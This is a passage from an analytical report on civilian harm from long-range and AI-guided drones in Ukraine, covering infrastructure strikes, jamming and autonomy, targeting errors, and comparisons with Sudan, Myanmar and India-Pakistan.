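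Interception still left some people worse off. If a missile is heading for a military base and debris from its interception kills a labourer in a suburb, the defender has protected soldiers but exposed a civilian. Interception then transfers risk, even when it lowers the total. Defenders can reduce this transfer by intercepting weapons earlier. Ukraine places some of its faster interceptors near the front so that they can reach drones before the drones fly over towns. A country as small as the UAE has less empty land for this, although it could intercept some weapons over the sea.

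### Damage to power, fuel and ports

Many long-range drones are aimed at things people depend on, so casualty figures leave out much of the damage they do. For *The Geography of Coercion*, CSIS researchers collected damage reports from Ukraine's air force and checked them against public evidence. They counted 358 reports in 2023, 650 in 2024 and 1,553 in 2025, more than a fourfold rise in two years.

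The comparison between regions uses damage-days, the number of days in a month on which a region had at least one damage report. If Kharkiv region has damage on five days in March, it has five damage-days, whether one drone or fifty hit it on each of those days.

| Type of region | Typical damage-days per month, 2023 | Typical damage-days per month, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line | 2 | 12 |
| Coastal and southern | 3 | 7 |
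| Rear | 2 | 3 |

In 2023 a typical front-line region and a typical rear region had damage equally often. By 2025 the front-line region had it four times as often. (These are medians, the middle values among all the months and regions in each group.)

Damage-days measure how often attacks cause damage, but not how much people lose. If a drone breaks windows in a region every day for 30 days, that counts as 30 damage-days, while a single attack that destroys a power station counts as one. The measure also can't rise above the number of days in a month, so it will understate further growth in places already hit most days. Because it counts damage rather than launches, a region with good air defences can look as though Russia rarely attacks it.

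The attack on the night of 12–13 December 2025 shows that a high interception rate can be misleading. Anokhin counted about 465 drones, of which Ukraine stopped roughly 90 percent. According to CSIS, the drones and the missiles launched with them left more than a million people without power, with Odesa region among the main targets that winter. The 48 drones and some missiles that got through were enough to cause this because a failed substation cuts off electricity to people far from the explosion and may overload the remaining lines.

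CSIS found that Russia often attacked the same substations repeatedly. These repeated attacks use up spare parts, slow repairs and can endanger repair crews. Russia has also carried out "double-tap" strikes in several large cities, in which a second weapon arrives after emergency workers have come to help victims of the first.

Around Odesa, power cuts also made it hard to keep the ports working. Elsewhere, Russia hit bridges, railways and gas production. Regions with more industry before the war suffered damage more often, as did regions with more people. Many regions have both, and CSIS said it couldn't tell which attracted the attacks.

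The damage is worst in winter. From November to February, the average number of damage-days was nearly 20 percent higher than in the rest of the year, and Russia launched about 24 percent more Shaheds. A power cut in January also does more harm than one in June, because most heating systems need electricity for their pumps. Damage-days count the same in both months, so they understate the harm in winter.

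### Ukrainian strikes on fuel and power

Ukraine attacks infrastructure too. Its long-range drones have repeatedly set fire to Russian oil refineries, which supply fuel to the army and money to the government. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency УНН (2026) reported that Trump had asked Zelenskyy to slow these attacks because they threatened to cause a global fuel crisis. If Trump was right, some of the harm would fall on people in countries that aren't fighting.

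Ukraine has also hit the power supply in Russian-occupied territory. In June 2025, Russian-installed officials said Ukrainian attacks had left about 700,000 people without electricity in occupied parts of the Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions. Most of these people are Ukrainian civilians. The claim comes from one party to the war, and independent monitors can't visit.

CSIS collected damage reports only from Ukraine, so its study can't be used to compare the two campaigns. They differ in at least one way that matters for civilians. An attack on a substation, on either side of the front, can immediately cut off heating to thousands of homes. A refinery fire doesn't have that immediate effect, though it threatens workers and may cause fuel shortages later. Neither army's count of destroyed targets shows how many people went without heat or water, or for how long.

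### Illness and deaths after power cuts

The UN has documented interrupted heating and power cuts at hospitals, but no reliable figure exists for how many Ukrainians have fallen ill or died as a result. HRMMU's casualty counts exclude these cases because its staff would have to show that a particular person would have lived if the power had stayed on. The records don't distinguish an old man with a weak heart who dies in an unheated flat from any other old man who dies in winter.

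Researchers could instead look for extra deaths across a whole population. Suppose that 40 people die on an ordinary day in a city of a million, and that a three-day power cut raises deaths by 10 percent. Twelve more people would die. Twelve deaths in one missile strike would be international news, but twelve spread over three days and across the city would be hard to distinguish from chance. A flu outbreak or a cold week could easily cause a larger change. The lack of a recorded toll is therefore poor evidence that power cuts are harmless.

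A researcher would have a better chance of measuring the effect over a whole winter, by comparing regions with long power cuts and regions with short ones. Even that would be difficult in Ukraine, because millions of people have moved and nobody knows exactly how many live in each region. Those who stay near the front also tend to be older, so their death rate would be higher even without power cuts.

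Other wars suggest that the toll could be large. In the 1991 Gulf War, estimates of deaths from wrecked infrastructure were far higher than estimates of civilians killed by bombs. But the Iraqi figures can't be applied to Ukraine, because Iraq also suffered sanctions and an uprising, and it lacked the generators, repair crews and foreign help that Ukraine has.

### Does stalemate at the front drive strikes on cities?

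CSIS argues that Russia has turned to long-range attacks because it can't win on the battlefield, much as Gartzke's theory predicts. If that is right, machines that protect soldiers may shift harm toward civilians.

Some of the timing fits the idea that harm moved from soldiers to civilians. CSIS estimates suggest that Ukrainian military casualties fell sharply in early 2026, while Russia was losing ground. In the same months, long-range weapons hurt 60 percent more civilians than a year earlier. CSIS describes the attacks as a strategy of punishment, and the extra launches in winter are consistent with an aim of making civilians suffer.

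But the front has moved little since the first year of the war, so the stalemate alone can't explain why damage rose fourfold after 2023, when CSIS counted only 358 damage reports. Increased drone production can explain the rise. Russia launched about 250 Shaheds in October 2022 and about 5,500 in October 2025.

Within 2026, the scale of Russia's drone attacks also followed changes in technology more closely than events at the front. Russia lost ground in April and May, and it launched 2,500 drones in a single week in mid-May. Harasym and colleagues found that the attacks declined noticeably once Ukrainian interceptors were shooting most of the drones down. The attacks grew again when Russia had enough jet-powered drones to get past those interceptors. If frustration at the front were the main cause, the attacks should have continued at the mid-May pace.

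The location of the damage also suggests, though less firmly, that Russia did not shift its attacks away from the battlefield. Damage grew fastest near the front, where flights are shorter and Russia can also use cheaper mid-range drones. A shift should have made it grow fastest in the rear. However, front-line regions include large cities such as Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia. CSIS also recorded where weapons caused damage, which isn't always where Russia aimed them, so western Ukraine may have escaped damage only because other regions' defences shot the drones down first.

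Stalemate probably makes attacks on cities more attractive to Russia's leaders, but cheap production and gaps in Ukraine's defences better explain the number and timing of attacks. If Russia begins to advance quickly in 2027 and still spends the planned $12 billion on drones to attack cities, stalemate will look like a much weaker explanation.

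## How jamming pushes weapons toward autonomy: engineering and field reports

Both armies in Ukraine run jammers along the front and around their cities, and a jammed drone usually crashes or misses. Few other weapons stop a machine with so little risk to people. By the end of 2024, both sides were using jamming to stop roughly 75 percent of radio-controlled drones, according to The Week's *Death from above*.

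When an army defeats jamming, the people the jamming protected are in danger again. If jamming stops three drones in four, drones that are immune to it will reach four times as many targets. Engineers on both sides have been looking for ways to make drones immune, and most of their solutions have software do part of the pilot's job.

### Why a nearby jammer beats a distant pilot

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. The receiver on a drone picks up the pilot's commands and the jammer's noise together. If the pilot and the jammer have equal transmitters and antennas, only their distances from the drone matter:

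Jammer's strength relative to the pilot's signal = (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose the target is 10.5 kilometres from the pilot, with a jammer right beside it.

| Drone's distance from pilot | Drone's distance from jammer | Jammer's relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 km | 5.25 km | 1 |
| 8 km | 2.5 km | About 10 |
| 9.5 km | 1 km | About 90 |
| 10 km | 0.5 km | 400 |

The pilot would need a transmitter 400 times as powerful to match the jammer at the last of these points. Real links can tolerate some noise, but terrain often puts the pilot at a further disadvantage, because hills and buildings block a distant signal once the drone flies low. The link therefore tends to fail in the last stretch of the flight. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs 18 seconds to cover the final 500 metres. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour moves 250 metres in that time, so a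 drone that flies straight on will miss it.

Satellite navigation is even easier to jam, because the satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. By the same formula, the signal reaching a drone from a jammer 10 kilometres away would be 4 million times as strong as the signal from an equally powerful transmitter on a satellite.

### Keeping the pilot connected

One response is frequency hopping, in which the pilot's transmitter and the drone keep switching channels together. A jammer that can't follow the switches has to spread its power across all the channels at once. If it covers 50 channels evenly, its advantage at 500 metres falls from 400 to 8. That still breaks the link, but the drone now gets within about 1.3 kilometres of the jammer, instead of 5.25, before the two signals are equal.

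The Institute for the Study of War (2026) relayed a report that Ukrainian forces had destroyed a Russian FPV drone that used frequency hopping and could fly up to 40 kilometres. The institute expected such drones to widen the kill zone. A better radio link can therefore endanger people who used to live or work out of range. The pilot also still has to transmit, and an enemy who detects the signal can locate the pilot. The advantage does not last long either. A drone officer in Ukraine's First Azov Corps, interviewed for TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, said that a set of frequencies that works today may be completely jammed in a month.

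Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by not using radio. Russia began flying them in autumn 2024, and they helped it cut Ukrainian supply lines in Russia's Kursk region. The pilot sees clear video until impact and gives off no radio signal for the enemy to trace. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russia has also used them as relay stations that extend the reach of its short-range drones to as much as 60 kilometres.

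The cable limits how far and how freely the drone can fly, and it has become expensive. A 50-kilometre spool used to cost around $300 and now costs around $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. If a fibre-optic drone costs about as much as a radio drone plus its spool, $100,000 now buys about 35 of them, down from about 150.

Fibre-optic cable leaves a person with more control than any other answer to jamming. The pilot can recognise a farmer and turn the drone away in the last second. But Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documented Russian pilots with working video links following and attacking civilians in Kherson, so a reliable link protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them.

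### Letting software finish the attack

With terminal guidance, software finishes the attack after the pilot has marked a target, so the drone can still hit it if the link fails. Early versions followed a patch of pixels and could lose a vehicle that drove into shadow. Newer ones recognise the object and can keep tracking it under trees.

A Ukrainian pilot with the callsign Mex told Reuters in November 2025 that he had hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. Pavlov and Hunder, who reported the interview, wrote that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such guidance systems and fitted some to thousands of drones. People in the industry told them that the software often still needed improvement and that its performance depended on conditions at the front.

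Mex's description also shows how the software can partly determine the target. It was trained to recognise objects such as cars and motorcycles. If he places a marker when the drone is 2 to 3 kilometres from a car, the software adjusts to the car. The pilot still chooses what to attack, but less exactly than one who steers all the way. If two cars are close together, the software may determine which one the drone hits.

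The best-known figure for the benefit comes from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for about $70. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, he said that one brigade's drone hit rate rose from 20 percent to 80 percent after it began using his products. With a $350 drone, that would cut the cost of a hit from $1,750 to about $525, including the module.

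Azhnyuk called the results preliminary, and he has a product to sell. He didn't say how many flights the brigade counted or whether the pilots, targets and jamming were the same before and after. His starting figure of 20 percent is plausible, since that would be the overall hit rate if jamming stopped 75 percent of drones and 80 percent of the rest hit something. But under those assumptions, a rise to 80 percent would mean that the software had completely cancelled the effect of jamming, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's own complaints. Testing the claim independently would require flying the same drones at the same targets with the software on and off.

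Even a smaller improvement would mean more hits from the same number of drones. Jamming, which used to save soldiers under attack without anyone firing a shot, has become a weaker defence.

### Finding the way without satellites

Terminal guidance helps only once the drone is close to its target. To get there without satellite navigation, some drones compare the ground below with stored maps. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukrainian units modify, does this with a downward-facing camera. Forces News reported that the Hornet starts transmitting only once far behind the Russian front line, so it crosses the most heavily jammed area without needing a link.

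This method depends on a clear camera view. In a test in western Ukraine, a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which set off to find it. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected its course and found the car. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover more than 30 kilometres in that time, which could take it into a nearby town or across a border.

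### Drones that search for their own targets

A drone that selects its own target needs no link at any point. The idea is older than the full-scale war in Ukraine. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) quotes a 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts on fighting in Libya. The panel reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, hunted down retreating forces allied with the commander Khalifa Haftar, along with their convoys. It said these weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

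The passage describes what the weapons were programmed to be able to do. The word "or" leaves open whether a piloted drone carried out any given attack, and the passage doesn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 without an operator's decision. It therefore doesn't show that a robot had killed on its own for the first time, as many people thought it did. Whittlestone and Clarke wrote only that autonomous weapons "may" have been used in combat for the first time.

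The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy makes a more specific claim about a Ukrainian test in 2024. He says ten quadcopters flew towards Russian lines near Chasiv Yar in what the company called "Terminator mode", set to destroy whatever they found. They reportedly killed two soldiers. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that the company has not repeated the trial. The drones sent back no video, so someone must have established the deaths in another way. The account comes from a manufacturer who wants Ukraine to relax its rules, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treated it as unconfirmed.

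The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that the drone, a small fixed-wing Molniya, was flying to a petrol station its operators had chosen in advance. There it was supposed to pick out an exact target itself, most likely propane tanks.

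Investigators based this partly on the Molniya drones they examined, which had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals. The wreckage of such drones contained small commercial Nvidia computers. These were unencrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, points out that the newspaper showed the wreckage of other drones but not of the one that killed the three people. Most of the technical findings come from Ukrainian officials, though Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two of the drones were its own.

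People had sent the drone to attack propane tanks at a civilian petrol station. On the way, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The software therefore didn't mistake Bubynets for a soldier. A pilot might have steered over the building, but a successful attack on the tanks could have killed more people.

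### Who decides what

Companies and armies describe very different machines as autonomous. Ukraine has no official definition of the term, as CSIS noted, and its military often uses "autonomous" to mean "uncrewed". It is more useful to ask which decision a person makes and when.

The Hornet is the most important current case because Ukraine has used so many of them. A defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, and that most strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The basic model flies about 50 kilometres. Ukrainian units have modified it in several ways, including adding Starlink satellite links to some drones. The Azov officer said that modified drones could reach 250 kilometres.

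That officer also gave the clearest account of who makes the decisions. Intelligence staff decide which kinds of vehicle matter most, and crews send drones to hunt along a section of road. The software can find a vehicle, identify its type and attack it without an operator, but under the corps' policy an operator makes the decision to strike. United24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* describes the same sequence, in which the software highlights objects and an operator approves one. Ten thousand drones in three months is about 110 a day across the whole army, so there is time for a person to approve every strike. The only evidence about whether someone always does comes from the people who fly the drones.

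Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, also builds a short-range drone called the Bumblebee. A source close to the company told Janes (2026) that the software identifies possible targets and the operator chooses among them, and that the company deliberately avoided full autonomy. Soldiers from the Khartiia brigade said the Bumblebee could work with or without a pilot, even under jamming, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Both accounts could be true if the soldiers meant that the drone needs no pilot once the operator has chosen a target.

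In air defence, Ukraine has tested an interceptor drone that automates 95 percent of an engagement. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors*, the operator watches the incoming drones, selects one and gives the order to attack. The interceptor then flies to the target, recognises it and destroys it. The ministry didn't explain how it arrived at 95 percent, but the remaining 5 percent includes the decision to attack.

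| System | What a person chooses | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | The target | Steers the last part of the flight |
| Bumblebee | One of the targets the software offers | Finds the candidates and guides the attack |
| Hornet, under Azov's policy | The road, the kinds of target, and each strike | Navigates, finds and classifies vehicles, steers the dive |
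| Automated interceptor | The drone to attack, and when | Pursues, recognises and destroys it |
| Russian Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | The site | Picks the exact target, with no link to anyone |
| "Terminator mode", as its maker describes it | The area | Attacks whatever it finds there |

Russia's best-documented equivalent is the Molniya, which it has been testing in this form over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 components useful for AI in captured Russian drones and other uncrewed systems. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, and more than half came from companies based in the United States. Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets. Those tests took place over occupied Crimea, and no deaths had been reported as of August 2026.

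Because of these tests, the Kyiv Independent's 2025 description of full autonomy as "well out of reach" is now outdated. Azhnyuk said that year that it was feasible in single demonstrations but nowhere near mass use, and the latter is still true of most of the front. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that people still flew Ukraine's drones by hand until the final approach.

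### When jamming fails, people guard the roads

When jamming stops working, defenders have to replace it with other measures, some of which need people. The Azov officer estimated that jamming now makes up only about 10 percent of efforts to stop drones. Russia has hung nets and sent up interceptor drones on roads far behind the front. The officer said it has also posted people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical routes there. At that spacing, 100 kilometres of road would take 2,000 people.

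The officer serves in one of the warring armies and may be exaggerating. But another Ukrainian commander, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, also described Russia putting more mobile teams of gunners on the highway to Crimea. Ukrainian pilots now often attack these teams first, because the convoy then stops and the trucks become easier to hit. Jammers can work without anyone standing in the open beside them, but gunners have to be close enough to shoot. By making jamming less useful, guidance software has probably exposed more Russian soldiers behind the front, in addition to the drivers it helps to hit.

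Automation can also protect people in cities. Russia has begun to fit jammers to its Shahed drones to cut the link between interceptors and their pilots, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). An interceptor that finishes the chase by itself is harder to jam, and the Shahed it destroys has nobody on board. The main dangers of a mistake are that the interceptor hits a friendly drone or a crewed aircraft, or that debris falls on someone.

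### Stray drones

A drone that has been jammed or spoofed still carries its explosive. A jammed drone falls wherever it loses control, and its munition may still go off when somebody finds it. Spoofing can move the danger further. If false signals make a drone's navigation system place it 5 kilometres east of its real position, it will correct its course and end up 5 kilometres too far west. A long-range drone that loses satellite navigation altogether may drift. An error of three degrees over 500 kilometres puts it about 26 kilometres from its target, where it could come down in an empty field, a village or another country.

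In September 2025, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, reported 19 violations of Polish airspace in one night during a Russian drone attack on Ukraine. Belarus said jamming had sent some drones off course, while Polish leaders said Russia had sent the drones deliberately. The wreckage alone is unlikely to settle the question, because a spoofed drone and one programmed to enter Poland can follow the same route. A large group is harder to explain as an accident than a single drone, but jamming over a wide area can misdirect many drones at once. This uncertainty is dangerous because a government has to decide how to respond before it knows whether anyone meant to attack.

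Drones that navigate by camera should stray less often, because neither jamming nor spoofing changes what the ground looks like. That would protect people near the route who have nothing to do with the target. How much it would help is uncertain, since the drone in the rain test also went astray and the one in Zaporizhzhia hit a building that its camera should have helped it avoid. Some of the other AI-guided drones in the Zaporizhzhia tests didn't explode on impact, so bomb disposal teams still had to deal with them.

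### Attacks that nobody can call off

A drone that can attack without a radio link can also attack after its pilot has lost the ability to call it off. With terminal guidance, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target flies on alone for 18 seconds. If it loses the link at 3 kilometres, it flies alone for almost two minutes, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the truck that the pilot marked. A Molniya without an antenna can't be recalled at any point after launch.

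A Hornet with a working satellite link may be safer in this respect than a jammed FPV drone, even though its software does more, because its operator can still refuse the strike. The operator can call off an attack only if the link works near the target, which is more likely for drones searching for targets in the rear, where there is less jamming.

Having a person approve each strike is also less of a safeguard if that person can't check what the software has found. A Ukrainian quoted by Radio Svoboda praised a system that marks a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it. This helps a pilot find a hidden gun, but the pilot may then be approving a strike based only on a square on a screen.

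### Mistaking civilians for targets

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that the software in Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person but could not tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. One reason was that most of the available training video came from cheap analogue cameras. Better cameras would help less with people than with vehicles, since a soldier in civilian clothes looks like a civilian on any camera.

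The categories can be a problem even when the software recognises them perfectly. Mex's system recognises cars and motorcycles, but both soldiers and residents use these near the front, and correctly identifying a car doesn't show who is in it.

The most important number for civilians is how often such software picks the wrong target. Azhnyuk's figure counts hits, Rozouvan's counts drones, and the ministry's describes how much of the work the interceptor does, but none of them includes an error rate. A useful test would show the software many civilian and military vehicles under realistic conditions, then count the military vehicles it missed and the civilian ones it marked as targets.

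If software marks 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 2 percent of civilian ones, the share of marked vehicles that are civilian still depends on how many of each use the road.

| Vehicles on the road | Military vehicles marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Civilian share of all marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 military, 100 civilian | 810 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 100 military, 900 civilian | 90 | 18 | 17% |

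The software is equally good in both rows, but on the second road one marked vehicle in six is civilian. The highways to Crimea carry civilian traffic as well as army trucks, so a system that did well on a closed military road could do much worse there.

Russian trucks have also appeared in zebra stripes and leaf patterns, apparently to confuse the recognition software. If developers respond by making the software less strict about what a military truck looks like, it will probably mark more civilian trucks too.

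Russian state media have accused the Hornet of this kind of error. In *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026), the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said that the Americans had let software choose and destroy targets entirely on its own and that the Hornet could hit a bus full of children. He offered no case or test to support this. Three months later, in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he said that the drone had no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and recognising objects. This doesn't refute his earlier claim, because preset algorithms can also mistake a bus for a truck.

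*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines an earlier use of AI in targeting, by the US military in Somalia. Civilian harm from American strikes increased around the time the military introduced AI there, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time, but it is a reason not to assume that software will make strikes safer.

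Some experts make that assumption, and their argument is reasonable. A drone that recognises objects can be programmed to avoid some of them, while an artillery shell can't. Kramer reported that these experts would even require weapons to have such software. A searching drone could spare people who would be killed by a shell or a drone sent to fixed coordinates, but it would probably do worse than a careful pilot with a clear picture. Officials said Russia programmed the drones in Zaporizhzhia to find petrol pumps and propane tanks, so better recognition would only have made them better at hitting civilian objects.

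### Does jamming make autonomy inevitable?

LB.ua headlined its interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, "It is already impossible to stop the development." The company sells guidance software, so it benefits if armies believe this, but the argument behind it is still serious. Each side jams the other's drones, so each has to make its own less dependent on radio, and a drone that needs no operator can't lose its connection to one. Euromaidan Press named resistance to jamming as the first reason for building autonomous weapons.

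The two armies' choices suggest that jamming alone doesn't determine how an army responds. Russia invested heavily in fibre-optic cable, which keeps a pilot in control to the end of the flight, while Ukraine used far less cable and adopted guidance software on a large scale. Cable now costs more than the earlier $300 a spool, which gives Russia more reason to look for alternatives and, like jamming, pushes it toward autonomy.

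Ukraine's shortage of people explains some of the push toward autonomy that jamming doesn't. Russia has about three times as much manpower, by the usual estimate, and Ukrainian developers told the Kyiv Independent that they hoped automation would make up for it. Pilots are also among the enemy's favourite targets. The Azov officer said that the software lets a crew launch several drones at once. If a 30-minute flight needs the operator for only one minute, that operator could in theory supervise 30 drones instead of steering one. In practice, several drones may find targets in the same minute, leaving the operator only seconds to look at each. Saving labour can therefore weaken human control even where the rules require it.

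Jamming and the need to save pilots' time both help explain the Hornet's autonomy. Jamming explains why it crosses the front by comparing the ground with a map. Its software also looks for trucks on roads where the drone has a satellite link and could send its pictures to a pilot, and saving pilots' time explains that better than jamming does. For interceptors, speed is a third reason, since software can react to a dodging Shahed faster than a person watching delayed video.

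Marketing may also account for some of the talk about autonomy. Bondar suspected this in 2025, saying that an AI label helped companies sell drones.

Jamming makes it very hard to finish a radio-controlled attack without software in the last seconds. But a drone can finish an attack on a target that a person chose, without choosing targets itself, and so far most armies' drones work this way. Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage, Small Wars Journal reported. The Azov officer's drones can already do this, and only the corps' policy requires an operator. A commander who was losing too many pilots could change that policy without changing the drones.

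## Comparing wars: Sudan, Myanmar, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, Nagorno-Karabakh

The war in Ukraine has combined enormous numbers of drones, almost five years of full-scale fighting, uneven air defences and an invading army that often attacks civilians. Because these factors occurred together, the war alone isn't enough to determine which of them raises the civilian toll most. Other recent wars had different combinations of these factors. Two lasted less than a fortnight, Israel stopped nearly every drone that Iran sent, and in Nagorno-Karabakh only one side had many drones.

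### Sudan

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023, and both use long-range drones. According to ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, Egypt, Russia, Iran and Turkey supply the army, and the United Arab Emirates supplies the RSF (*How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?*, 2026). Sudan Tribune (2026) reported an assessment that each side could replace the drones it lost. Most civilians have little or no air defence.

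ACLED counted 515 drone strikes in 2025, which killed at least 2,670 people, including both fighters and civilians. There were 81 percent more strikes than in 2024 but almost seven times as many deaths, so the average number of deaths per strike rose from about 1.4 to 5.2. The two sides may have used bigger weapons or hit more crowded places.

OHCHR, the UN human rights office, counts only civilians. It confirmed more than 2,230 killed between January and October 2026, over 1,630 of them by drones, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Drones killed at least 306 people in the first three weeks of October alone, in attacks that OHCHR attributed to both sides, allAfrica reported.

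Yet the total number of civilian deaths that OHCHR documented has fallen since drones became the main cause.

| Period | Civilians killed | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,238 | 353 |
| January–June 2025 | 3,384 | 564 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,390 | 232 |
| July–October 2026 | 840 | 210 |

The drones probably didn't cause this fall. Of the civilians killed in early 2025, 990 died outside the fighting, mainly in executions and attacks on villages, according to OHCHR's *Human Rights Situation in the Sudan*. In March 2025 army air strikes on a market in the village of Tora killed at least 350 people, about a fifth as many as drones killed in the first ten months of 2026. The second half of 2025 was worse, because RSF fighters massacred residents when they captured the city of El Fasher in October. Killings of civilians in 2025 were more than two and a half times the 2024 level,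 according to Ghanem (2026), *UN rights chief says civilian deaths in Sudan war more than doubled*. Drones became the main cause of death partly because other kinds of killing declined.

In Sudan, the weapons have changed more than the targets. OHCHR documented 38 attacks on markets with weapons of all kinds in the first half of 2025, and 39 by drones alone in the same period a year later. Drones have also reached places that ground troops hadn't. In May 2025 RSF drones attacked Port Sudan almost daily for a week, hitting the main substation, fuel stores, the port and the airport. Between 20 October and 4 November 2026, 29 drone strikes attributed to the RSF hit power and fuel sites in 11 states. The blackouts interrupted dialysis, surgery and water supplies for people far from any front line.

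OHCHR does most of this work remotely. Phone and internet cuts prevent staff from confirming some deaths, and witnesses to executions may keep quiet for fear of revenge, so part of the fall could be due to less reporting. Figures for soldiers are less reliable. ACLED puts direct deaths in the whole war at 59,000 or more, which it considers almost certainly too low, and that total doesn't separate fighters from civilians.

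### Myanmar

In Myanmar the weaker side got drones first. After the army seized power in February 2021, resistance groups that had no aircraft began fitting bombs to camera drones and crop-spraying drones. In January 2024 they carried out more than 130 drone attacks, while the army carried out five or six, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*. By February 2025 the army was carrying out more drone attacks than the resistance.

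ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), based partly on 17 interviews with fighters, defectors and observers, explains how this happened. The army bought drones and training from China and Russia, copied the rebels' designs and put jammers in almost all its major bases. It also asked China to stop drone parts from reaching the rebels. The price the rebels paid for a farm drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to $6,250 two years later.

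Early on, drones spared some rebel fighters in Myanmar. The rebels used them to capture the town of Shadaw without a firefight or any casualties of their own. Jamming then put some fighters back at risk, as the loss of supply robots can in Ukraine. One small group in the Sagaing region went back to fighting on foot after jammers brought down seven of its drones. At Falam, where the army kept its jammers running, the rebels took the last base with rifles and ground assaults.

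Soldiers can depend on drones for supplies too. In September 2026 the Arakan Army, a rebel force, used electronic warfare to bring down eight-rotor drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged garrison, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. Such a crash need not kill anyone, but it may leave the soldiers waiting for the drone short of food or ammunition.

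By May 2025 the army's drone strikes had killed at least 191 people, 158 of them civilians. ACLED records drone strikes during battles as part of the battle, so this count omits many fighters' deaths and overstates the civilian share. The count is also small compared with the toll from all air attacks. UN News (2026) reported that the army's air strikes killed at least 982 civilians in 2025, 53 percent more than the year before. Crewed aircraft probably caused most of those deaths.

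Some of those aircraft are paramotors, which are as improvised as the drones. A paramotor is a paraglider with an engine, and it carries up to three soldiers who shoot or drop bombs. ACLED recorded two incidents involving paramotors in 2024 and 353 in 2025, according to The Guardian (2026). UN investigators found that civilians have trouble detecting both paramotors and drones in time (IIMM, *Myanmar Mechanism investigations reveal deliberate attacks on civilians by the Myanmar military*). An army can evidently make air attacks cheap and hard to notice while still using crewed aircraft.

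From August 2025 to January 2026, the UN verified at least 702 civilian deaths in Myanmar and attributed all of them to the army. Jets, drones, paramotors and gyrocopters caused 505 of them, or 72 percent, according to figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Myanmar army killed over 700 civilians in six months* (2026). A UN spokeswoman said this didn't rule out killings of civilians by other armed groups. Nobody has a reliable count of dead soldiers. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* reports more than 13,700 conflict deaths of all kinds in the first eleven months of 2025.

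### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. Layton reports in *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* that India used drones and guided artillery against seven sites near the border and cruise missiles against targets further away. Pakistan responded the next night by sending 300 to 400 drones to 36 places, by India's count. Indian officials told StratNews Global that their gunners shot down many of the drones with Cold War anti-aircraft guns linked to modern radar.

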